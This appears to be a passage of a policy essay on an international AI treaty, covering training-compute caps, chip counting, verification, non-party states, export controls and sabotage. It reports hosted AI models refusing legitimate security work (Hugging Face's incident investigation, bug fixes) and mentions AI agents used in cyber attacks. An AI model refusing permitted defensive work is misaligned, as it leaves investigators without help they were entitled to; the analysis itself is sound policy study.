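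Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A comparable discovery could make a cap obsolete before the parties met to revise it.

The draft therefore restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose training, make AI chips more efficient, or let people train dangerous models across scattered sites. The technical body would classify each restricted topic as either prohibited or controlled, and researchers could continue controlled work under supervision. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general AI ability. This may be hard to judge, because a method that lets a medical model learn from fewer examples could also help a general-purpose model.

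American courts might strike down these limits. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind models, though not the weights. In their view, classifying AI research would be a classic "prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication, which courts very rarely allow. The US government automatically classifies some nuclear research, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

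Checking compliance with limits on research would mean monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This would probably catch a large company that ignored the rules, but it would be much worse at finding a few people with an unusual idea. It would also give an authoritarian government a good excuse to monitor its scientists.

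It would also become less useful as AI systems did more of the research. In 2025 the draft assumed that existing systems could not substantially advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues now see evidence for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they are less sure how dangerous it would be. They prefer to set thresholds for automated research and then give companies incentives to shift resources away from the riskiest work, but they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. Their approach is less intrusive than a ban, but a company might refuse the incentive when it was about to overtake a rival.

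### Counting the chips

To verify a cap on training, inspectors first have to know how many chips exist and where they are. The small number of chip makers gives inspectors a good starting point. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and track them to data centres.

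Existing chips are harder to count. Some owners have sold or moved their chips, smugglers have taken others across borders, and China is developing its own supply chain. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough for a very large training run.

How large depends on speed. Assume, as before, that each H100 achieves 40% of its maximum, which is 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. That gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then takes about 289,000 chip-days, which the owner can divide among any number of chips:

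| Size of the run | Chip-days | With 10,000 chips | With 1,000 chips | With 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289,000 | 29 days | 289 days | About 8 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28,900 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2,890 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

To secretly exceed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month, a country would have to hide about 10,000 chips, or about 1,000 if the cap were ten times lower. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the larger site would need 14 megawatts and the smaller one 1.4 megawatts. The smaller site could look like an ordinary factory from outside. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 would be hard to find.

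A cheat willing to take a full year could use an even smaller site, with about 800 chips to reach 10²⁵ FLOP or about 80 to reach 10²⁴. Newer chips or less precise arithmetic would reduce these numbers further. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of maximum speed, which gives about two and a half times as much computation per chip as in the estimates above.

A low cap therefore leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous but is harder to enforce. The low filter for testing that the earlier section recommended is also harder to enforce, but this matters less because most developers would declare their models and a few evasions would not ruin the system. A cap between rivals might be ruined by one hidden site.

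### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors who have found a data centre must still work out what it is doing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, recommends turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. An inspector could check that "these 5,000 chips answered customers' questions in March and trained nothing", but "this company develops AI responsibly" is too vague. The paper groups verification methods into three types, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and warns that they differ in maturity and need more testing.

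Some methods rely on physical differences between training a model and using it. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. They could also measure electricity, heat and network traffic. But these differences depend on current training methods. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which looks a lot like answering questions.

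Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare every job and then rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If 5% of the declared jobs were false and inspectors reran 60 jobs, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false job. But at a site with 100,000 chips, 5% would be 5,000 chips, enough to complete a 10²⁵ run in 58 days, so inspectors would have to take their sample within weeks. They would also need a secure way to rerun the jobs without learning the company's secrets.

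Chips might eventually report their own use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable mechanisms for this would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available within months. Until then, they would keep inspectors on site and switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Military data centres could have less intrusive checks. The two governments might not sign without that exception, but military sites are also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project. Continuous monitoring is most useful at declared civilian sites, because it helps little without a declaration to compare with what the chips do.

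### Finding what parties hide

For undeclared sites, parties would rely on short-notice inspections, intelligence and informants. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country and requires access within 24 hours. In a day, operators could delete files and send copies of a model elsewhere, but they would find it much harder to remove thousands of chips and the cooling they need. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to prove that a secret data centre existed than what it had been used for. The agreement should make an undeclared cluster a violation in itself, as the draft does.

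Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, trace purchases and use satellites to look for unusual electricity use and construction, but they could miss a small cluster inside an ordinary data centre. They might also be wrong, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and a government often cannot publish its evidence without exposing its sources. The draft obliges the technical body to pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. This would help them check each other, but smaller parties would be giving both powers detailed information about their computing infrastructure.

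Whistleblowers can reveal activities that satellites cannot detect, as Vladimir Pasechnik did with the Soviet germ programme. Under the draft, parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and employees could report violations even if they had signed confidentiality agreements. People on a secret military project might still be too frightened to talk, and others might make false accusations for money or revenge.

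The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on the size of the project. In an invented example, each worker has a 0.2% chance a year of doing so, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then about 86% a year in a project with 1,000 workers and under 10% in one with 50. If AI systems replaced most of the researchers, a secret project would have far fewer people who could expose it.

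### A framework first, with protocols later

Governments do not have to accept all these controls at once. They could sign a framework convention, a treaty with general duties and permanent institutions, and add stricter rules later in separate treaties called protocols. The usual model is the pair of treaties that protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties mainly to research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on the chemicals that deplete ozone.

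The Montreal Protocol also has a good procedure for tightening limits. The parties try to agree by consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can change the limits for everyone without ratification. An AI protocol could use a similar rule for thresholds, although the United States and China would probably insist on a veto.

An AI framework could begin with common tests, security for model weights and a duty to report incidents. These measures are useful even if countries can't verify each other's compliance well. The parties could also pay for joint trials of chip monitoring, since a later cap would depend on it. MIRI proposes a gradual path too, from hotlines and shared information to notice of major training runs and then to verified limits.

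Governments might sign the framework and never agree on the difficult controls. The UN climate convention dates from 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol did not take effect until 2005, the United States never ratified it, and global emissions kept rising. AI could change a great deal in 13 years. Drafters could reduce this risk by writing the text of a training cap in advance and naming the test result that would require the parties to vote publicly on it within, say, 60 days, though governments could still vote no.

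## How countries outside an agreement can weaken it

Even if every party kept to a cap on training, a company in a country that never signed could legally exceed it. The damage would depend mostly on which country stayed out. China's absence would do more damage than Bolivia's, because China could train a frontier model next year and Bolivia could not.

| Type of non-party | Examples, if they stayed out | What it could do | What it would lack |
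|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | The United States, China | Build the forbidden system, then sell or publish it | Very little, though China still has trouble replacing foreign chips |
| Supplier of chips or their parts | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea | Equip a country that the parties want to cut off | Usually a leading AI company of its own |
| Host of rented data centres | Malaysia | Let foreign companies train models there | Control over the supply of new chips |
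| Country with few chips | Bolivia and most others | Take in researchers and publish new methods | The means to train a frontier model |

Some countries belong in several rows, and the United States belongs in the first three. South Korea is listed because it makes memory chips. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose draft agreement was described earlier, two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. South Korea could therefore supply another non-party with this memory even if it had no interest in building a dangerous system itself.

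The team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That seems right for Bolivia or Iran, but it assumes that China joins. If China stayed out, it would keep trying to replicate each step of the supply chain, though the team says this is going slowly. An agreement among the right dozen countries could easily achieve more than one with 180 parties.

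### How long a halt would last

The most obvious thing a non-party can do is build what the parties have forbidden. Suppose that the parties stop where they are and one outsider carries on. The parties stay ahead for

time = lag ÷ speed,

where the lag is how many months the outsider is behind, and the speed is its rate of progress as a fraction of the frontier's rate before the halt. An outsider that starts seven months behind and moves at the frontier's old pace draws level in seven months. If it has fewer chips and moves at a quarter of that pace, it needs 28.

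| Lag at the start | Full speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |

These lags are the smallest, average and largest gaps between American and Chinese models since 2023 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. More recently, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

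Those two numbers don't quite match. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Perhaps the leading models improved unusually fast this year, so a model four months behind trailed by more points than usual. The gap in points is the better guide for a halt, because the outsider would have to close it by itself.

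Other measures show a smaller gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), says the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". It reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was 2.7% ahead in March. But no Chinese model has led Epoch's index since 2023, so the estimated gap depends heavily on what an index measures.

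Then in July the Chinese company MoonshotAI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that the company published and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Developers tend to publish tests that flatter their models, but an outside index also placed K3 third, behind those two models. A negotiator should probably plan for a lag of four to seven months, though it could turn out to be longer.

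The calculation leaves out several things, some of which change the answer a lot. It assumes that the danger begins exactly where the parties stopped. If they stopped a year short of it, the outsider would have 19 months of progress to make instead of seven. That would add only a year at full speed, but four years at a quarter of the speed, for a total of more than six.

It also assumes that the parties make no progress, but Finke points out that a limit on training compute would not pause AI. If the parties still advanced at a quarter of the old pace and the outsider at half, the gap would close at a quarter of the old pace, and a seven-month lead would last 28 months. But the parties would also be getting closer to dangerous AI.

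The outsider's speed is the hardest number to guess. A developer that is behind can learn from the leaders' published research and train on their models' answers. A halt would stop the supply of new material, but it might also send the outsider many customers, investors and engineers. A general index also doesn't measure any particular danger. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If the headline is right, the lag in hacking may be shorter than the lag in general ability.

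The formula works only if a party to the agreement is in the lead. An agreement among the states that signed in New York and Paris would leave out both the United States and China, so a halt in Norway and Canada would gain no time.

### What outsiders can publish and sell

A country outside the agreement can also do harm without catching up, by letting its companies publish open-weight models that the parties would have restricted to vetted customers. A criminal in Oslo could download one the same day. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated cyber attack on Taiwan's government. Restrictions on closed models would not stop an attack like that.

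If open models continue to match closed ones after an average of four months, keeping a dangerous closed model from the public protects people for about that long. This delay is useful against cyberattacks, since companies can find and repair many of their software's flaws in that time. It is much less useful against biological threats, because even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year.

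Honest customers want less restricted models as well. To reconstruct the July attack, Hugging Face's security team had to give an AI model a log of more than 17,000 events, including real attack commands. The team first tried a model from a leading American company, according to Fortune (2026), but the model's protections blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that such protections can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

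This is good evidence of demand for models with fewer restrictions, but GLM-5.2 also had another advantage. The team ran it on its own computers, so neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company. An American open-weight model would have had the same advantage if it had been good enough. Hugging Face also says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Still, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that an American ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool that worked.

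The episode affected the argument in Washington within days. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He mentioned 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused, though this claim comes from a single developer. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider what other public models can already do, and Sacks applied similar reasoning to a whole country.

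Companies in member countries would probably make the same argument. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that firms with safety costs would lose business to firms without them and then lobby their governments to stay out. Companies in countries outside the agreement would also lobby against joining, since they could make huge profits near the limit and would pay for little of the damage if something went wrong. A product from outside can therefore weaken an agreement by selling well, even if it hasn't hurt anyone.

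### Firms, researchers and methods that cross borders

Climate agreements have a similar problem. Scott Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that when only some countries cut emissions, carbon-intensive industries gain an advantage in the others, and emissions there rise. Economists call this trade leakage.

AI development could move abroad much faster than steelmaking because a company can rent computers in another country without moving its staff. A French developer that needed permission for a training run in France might do the work in Malaysia instead. The French government could forbid this, but it would have to find out about the run to enforce the ban, and inspectors would have no right to enter the Malaysian data centre. A dishonest government could also send its own secret research abroad. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that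 the mere suspicion of this could undermine trust between the parties.

Skilled people can also move to countries outside the agreement. The team notes that relatively few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a handful of them could help a non-party a great deal. An engineer who has managed large training runs would be valuable to a country with thousands of chips, but fairly harmless if the country had none.

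A researcher with few chips can still work on methods that need less computing. Once someone publishes such a method, a secret laboratory in a country that has joined the agreement can use it too. Suppose a country has a hundredth of the computing it would need today to train a dangerous model. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, the country will have enough in a little over four years. If it falls by a factor of six, the country will have enough in about two and a half.

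The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a state with little computing power would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. This is probably right for a small country working alone, because the usual estimates of progress reflect the whole industry's work, including experiments that need a lot of chips. The conclusion is much less reassuring if the country outside the agreement is China.

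### How outsiders affect the parties' decisions

Even harmless non-parties cost the parties money, because the parties have to monitor them to confirm that they are harmless. In an invented example with 195 countries, monitoring each non-party costs $10 million a year, and the parties split the total equally. If 20 countries have joined, each pays $87.5 million a year to monitor the other 175. If 100 have joined, each pays $9.5 million. Countries that join early therefore pay the most per year. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects small countries to be the most hesitant to join, since the cost is large relative to their economies and they have few spies of their own.

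A powerful country outside the agreement can also give members a reason to leave. If one country races to build superintelligence, the others may try to sabotage its project. The team warns that countries with enough chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt that sabotage will work.

Finke thinks that if a non-party had a realistic chance of overtaking the parties, this would probably be a legal ground for withdrawal. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. That would be hard to claim here, so an agreement would be safer with its own withdrawal clause.

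Finke recommends a withdrawal notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre to date took to build. The MIRI draft would require twelve. If a non-party started seven months behind and moved at full speed, it would draw level seven months into the halt. A government that gave notice on the first day of the halt would be free three months before that point under Finke's rule, but under the MIRI rule it would still be bound for five months after it. The disadvantage of a short notice period is that it also suits a party that just wants to race.

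Parties may ask for easier terms instead of leaving. After the United States announced it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Canada and Japan worried about losing industry to countries without limits. As Barrett recounts, they insisted on generous credit for their carbon "sinks", such as forests, before they would ratify. The credit got them to ratify but weakened the agreement. Japan or Britain could similarly demand a higher training limit for its own companies for as long as the United States stayed outside.

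### Why a state might stay out

A government might stay out of an agreement because it thinks AI is safe or wants to win the race to build it. But a government that fears dangerous AI and wants everyone to stop building it may also have a reason not to join. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains why with a simple model of self-enforcing agreements, which survive without a world government to enforce them.

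In a model with ten identical states, each member gives up 3.5 units of benefit by joining, and its restraint gives 1 unit to every state, including itself and those outside the agreement. With *z* members, an outsider therefore gets *z* and a member gets *z* − 3.5.

| Number of members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | There are no outsiders |

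Three members would each lose 0.5 by restraining themselves, so they would agree not to, and everyone would get 0. With four members, each gains 0.5 from restraint. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop restraining themselves and the leaver would get 0. No outsider wants to join, because it gets 4 by staying out and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member. The agreement is therefore stable at four members.

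This is a poor result for the world, because the ten states get a total of 26, compared with 65 if all had joined. Each of the six outsiders also gets eight times as much as each member, so every state would like to be one of the six.

In Barrett's model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the ratio of the cost of joining to the benefit each member provides. Suppose there are ten states and each member provides a benefit of 1. At a cost of 9.5, all ten would join, but each would gain only 0.5. At a cost of 1.5, full membership would give each state 8.5, but only two would join, so cooperation is weakest where the potential gains are largest. Barrett finds that three countries can be too many for cooperation on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others.

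The model also assumes that every member keeps its promises. The fifth state stays out because it can benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself, so even perfect chip monitoring, which only detects cheating, would not persuade it to join.

But real states differ from one another. Most of the governments that signed the New York text have no leading AI developer, so they would give up little through restraint and contribute little by it, while the United States would do far more of both. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett writes that such differences can make cooperation easier, since one country may gain enough to bear most of the burden itself.

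The prediction that agreements will be small is also less firm than it appears from the arithmetic. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, note that economists had based it on particular mathematical examples. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes a different kind of self-enforcing agreement, in which members do a little more each time a country joins and a little less when one leaves. This rewards countries for joining even before the last critical member arrives.

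### When one outsider is enough

In Barrett's model, each extra member makes the world a bit better off. This fits greenhouse gases, because a tonne that Denmark doesn't emit helps regardless of what India does, but it doesn't fit a danger that one reckless project could bring on everyone. Economists call that kind of danger a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on whoever does the least.

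Disease eradication is the usual example. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods suggests that the world may have eradicated smallpox only because of a break in Sudan's civil war. Barrett's chapter adds that a treaty may be the wrong tool for such problems, because success requires every country to take part.

The reasons for staying out are different too. Suppose joining still lowers a state's payoff by 3.5, but each of the ten states gets 10 if all of them join and nothing if even one stays out. If nine have joined, the tenth gets 6.5 by joining and 0 by refusing, so it can't gain by free riding. Full membership is therefore stable. But a state that joins while another refuses loses 3.5 and gains nothing, so it is also stable for nobody to join, which makes this a ten-player version of the earlier stag hunt.

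Agreement is much harder to reach among ten states than between two. If a state thinks that each of the other nine will join independently with the same probability, that probability must be above 89% for joining to be worthwhile. With only one other state, it would need to be above 35%. If a single government valued avoiding the danger at only 2, it would not give up 3.5 to join, and the other nine would then have no reason to join either.

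Real AI projects probably lie between these two models, because a reckless developer might get lucky. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 40% a year. If four of them stop, it falls to 26%, and if nine stop, it falls to 5%. But over 20 years, the last developer would still have a 64% chance of causing a catastrophe. Partial membership mostly gives people more time, which is valuable if they use it to make AI safer or persuade the last developer to stop.

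Partial membership helps more reliably against several other dangers. Containing agents during tests helps even if only one developer does it. A hotline between Washington and Beijing needs only two members. Finding flaws in widely used software takes only one participant, which can even be outside the agreement. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, according to Axios. Once developers repair those flaws, everyone who installs the update is safer.

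AI help with biological weapons is closer to the weakest-link case, because a terrorist will look for the least protected model that is capable enough to help. Rules in twenty countries would not stop someone from downloading an unprotected model released in another country. They would still reduce the number of such models and probably delay the first one.

Even for the weakest-link dangers, an agreement doesn't need every country at once. Bolivia doesn't have to join yet, because it can't build the system in question. While only a few states can, a small agreement that included them all could cover nearly all of the immediate danger. Cooperation is also easiest among small numbers in Barrett's model, where two states can always sustain it fully. But each time the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls, more states will have to join.

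## What parties can do about countries that stay outside

In the ten-state example, once four states have joined, each of the others is 2.5 better off staying out, because it would lose 3.5 by joining and gain only 1 from its own restraint. Parties can close that gap by rewarding members or penalising outsiders. If that fails, they can try to keep an outsider from getting the chips it would need. Under the harshest proposals, they would destroy its data centres.

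### Rewards for joining

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes offering new members time on the parties' AI chips for socially useful work. Poorer members would also get technical help, and richer members would pay part of their costs. The version of the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It adds that only parties could own or run chips that might contribute to superintelligence, so another reward for joining would be permission to keep using them.

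The parties could share computing with poorer members cheaply. Suppose they set aside 10,000 H100s for 100 poorer members and could otherwise rent out each chip for $2 an hour. They would give up about $175 million a year in rent, and each poorer member would get computing worth $1.75 million a year. But in the invented monitoring example, each of 100 parties paid $9.5 million a year to watch the outsiders. A poor country would still lose money by joining unless richer parties also paid its share of the monitoring.

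The parties to the Montreal Protocol used money in this way. China and India stayed out at first, partly because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals cost more and rich countries had done most of the damage. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since approved more than $4 billion.

Someone has to provide the reward, though. If ten identical states each paid in 2.5 and got 2.5 back, none would have more reason to join. Rewards work when the giver gives up less than the receiver gains, or when a rich country gains enough from the agreement to pay for others. An outsider can also make a rival offer. Chinese companies already give away open-weight models, which makes supervised access to someone else's models less attractive.

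### Trade measures

If a threatened trade ban persuades every state to join, no country loses trade because of it. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989. Its parties stopped importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

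The ban probably helped, but the fund was operating at the same time, and chemical companies had developed substitutes that made joining fairly cheap. A halt to frontier AI would cost the leading country much more.

A ban also needs enough members behind it. Suppose that, in the ten-state example, each member's ban costs an outsider 0.5:

| Members so far | What an outsider gets | What it would get by joining |
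|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

With four members, the penalty for staying outside is only 2, which is too small to make more states join. Once six have joined, the penalty is 3 and every other state wants to join. This calculation leaves out the trade that members themselves lose under the ban, which may tempt them to make exceptions.

For AI, the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests banning imports of AI services from non-parties. That could work against a company that sells a chatbot to banks. It would do little about an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or about a car designed with a forbidden model. The Montreal parties had a similar problem with goods that were made using the banned chemicals but didn't contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They concluded in 1993 that banning such goods was impractical.

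They did write one exception that an AI agreement should copy, which lets a non-party keep trading if the parties find that it follows the rules anyway. This would spare Taiwan the kind of harm that the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules do to it. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and they suggest a similar one for its chip factories.

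### Denying chips

Few companies make advanced chips or the tools for making them, so parties that control these companies can cut off supplies to a country outside the agreement. That country's existing chips would then wear out or become obsolete.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, so American officials filed a new rule on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export control office, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries.

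Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country more than a set amount of computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and 39 days to perform 10²⁴. The rule would therefore hinder a frontier training run but still allow many runs that the MIRI draft would ban.

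The US licence requirement for remote access also covers chips that left the United States years ago. Data centres that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). They also need one to train a model on the chips for a listed country's companies. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need licences for the chips themselves. The Vanguard USA reports that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

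An AI agreement could use every part of this rule except its purpose, which is to protect an American lead. A Chinese company cannot escape the restriction by testing its models or containing its agents, so the rule gives China no reason to accept any safety standard. Parties to an agreement would have to promise to lift such controls for a state that joined and let inspectors in. Singapore, which signed the New York declaration in September, is on the American list of risky destinations.

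The rule may not survive in court. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

Smuggling is a bigger weakness. The Washington think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. The American government has also relaxed its controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

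Denying a country chips also pushes it to make its own. Huawei already sells AI chips in China, and each new restriction brings it more customers. After four years of controls, Chinese models are perhaps four to seven months behind. Without the controls, they might have caught up, or China might have had less reason to build its own chip industry. Nobody can test this, but chip denial seems more likely to delay a large country by months than to keep it out permanently.

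### Rules that follow people and companies

A country can apply its laws to its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The MIRI draft would forbid parties from assisting prohibited research anywhere, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team would have them apply the ban to their people and firms. Funding, hosting, supervising and teaching would all count as assistance. Scher and colleagues have in mind a company in one country that hires someone in a second to run chips in a third. Without such a rule, each of the three governments could say the forbidden work happened elsewhere.

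In October 2022 the United States barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and some American executives had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. The rule took effect much faster than a treaty could have, because no one abroad had to agree to it.

But it had no effect on Chinese engineers, who do most of the work in China. A researcher who moves abroad and never comes home is also hard to arrest. The MIRI Technical Governance Team therefore also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research. Western governments did this for Soviet weapons scientists through a centre that opened in 1994. Those scientists' salaries had collapsed, so modest grants could keep them at home. But a leading AI researcher can earn millions of dollars a year, and a state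 that wanted to race would probably pay more than a research fund could.

### Law that binds without consent

Customary international law can bind states that never accepted a treaty. It consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. The usual view is that a state can escape a new custom only by objecting persistently while the custom is forming. The American statements at the United Nations this autumn would be a good start towards such an objection.

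Parties may already be able to use an old rule of customary international law, under which a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to violate another state's rights. In 1949 the International Court of Justice applied this rule to Albania, which must have known about the mines in its waters that had killed 44 British sailors. A government would probably violate the same rule if it knew that AI agents run by one of its companies were breaking into foreign computers but did nothing to stop them. The rule is less useful for an accident like the Medicare breach, which nobody outside OpenAI had noticed. Enforcement is also slow, and Albania did not pay compensation until the 1990s.

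No customary international law prohibits training dangerous models. If the main AI powers joined a treaty and obeyed it for years, its rules could become customary law and bind countries outside the treaty, but by then few countries whose compliance matters would still be outside.

The UN Security Council can act much faster. In April 2004, soon after A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network became public, it adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass and enforce laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and to control exports of related materials. The resolution bound India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan was then on the Council and voted for it. Almost every state has since reported on its laws, but the committee that reads the reports cannot punish anyone, and many countries' controls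 are still incomplete.

The laws that Resolution 1540 requires would already cover a company that knowingly helped terrorists make a biological weapon, but probably not one whose chatbot helped them by accident. A new resolution could close that gap by requiring every state to make its developers prevent such help and protect the weights of dangerous models from theft.

The United States, China and Russia might all accept this, because it would restrain private groups but not their own programmes. It would therefore not stop a government from racing to build dangerous AI. A permanent member would probably veto a resolution that capped training. Permanent members also use the veto to protect friendly states, as Russia did in March 2024 when it blocked the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

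### Sabotage and force

The MIRI draft would let any party take "protective actions" against a state, whether or not that state has joined, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the party should first try trade sanctions, asset and visa restrictions and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project with cyber attacks, seize chips or destroy data centres by military force.

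The draft requires any action to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the target country's government. Other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out these terms makes the threat clearer and abuse harder.

However, the review of these attacks is too weak. The Executive Council would judge each attack afterwards, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection. The promise not to retaliate also binds only parties, and the country under attack may not be a party.

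The legal basis is doubtful too. The UN Charter bans the use of force except with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft relies on self-defence, but a training run is not an armed attack, and a treaty cannot override the Charter. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. Iraq then started a larger weapons programme in secret.

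Scher and colleagues also cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran. It destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more.

A strike on a data centre would also cause only a limited delay. The owner might rebuild within months and resume training from a copy of the model stored elsewhere. The delay would be much longer if the owner could not replace its chips, so force would be of little use unless the parties also kept the owner from getting new ones.

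Attackers can also hit the wrong target. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan. Officials believed it was making an ingredient of nerve gas, but they never produced convincing public evidence. Data centres are even harder to tell apart from outside. In a hypothetical case, intelligence agencies watch 200 suspicious sites, two of which are training a forbidden model. The agencies correctly identify 95% of real projects and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. They would identify about 12 targets, and about 10 of those would be harmless.

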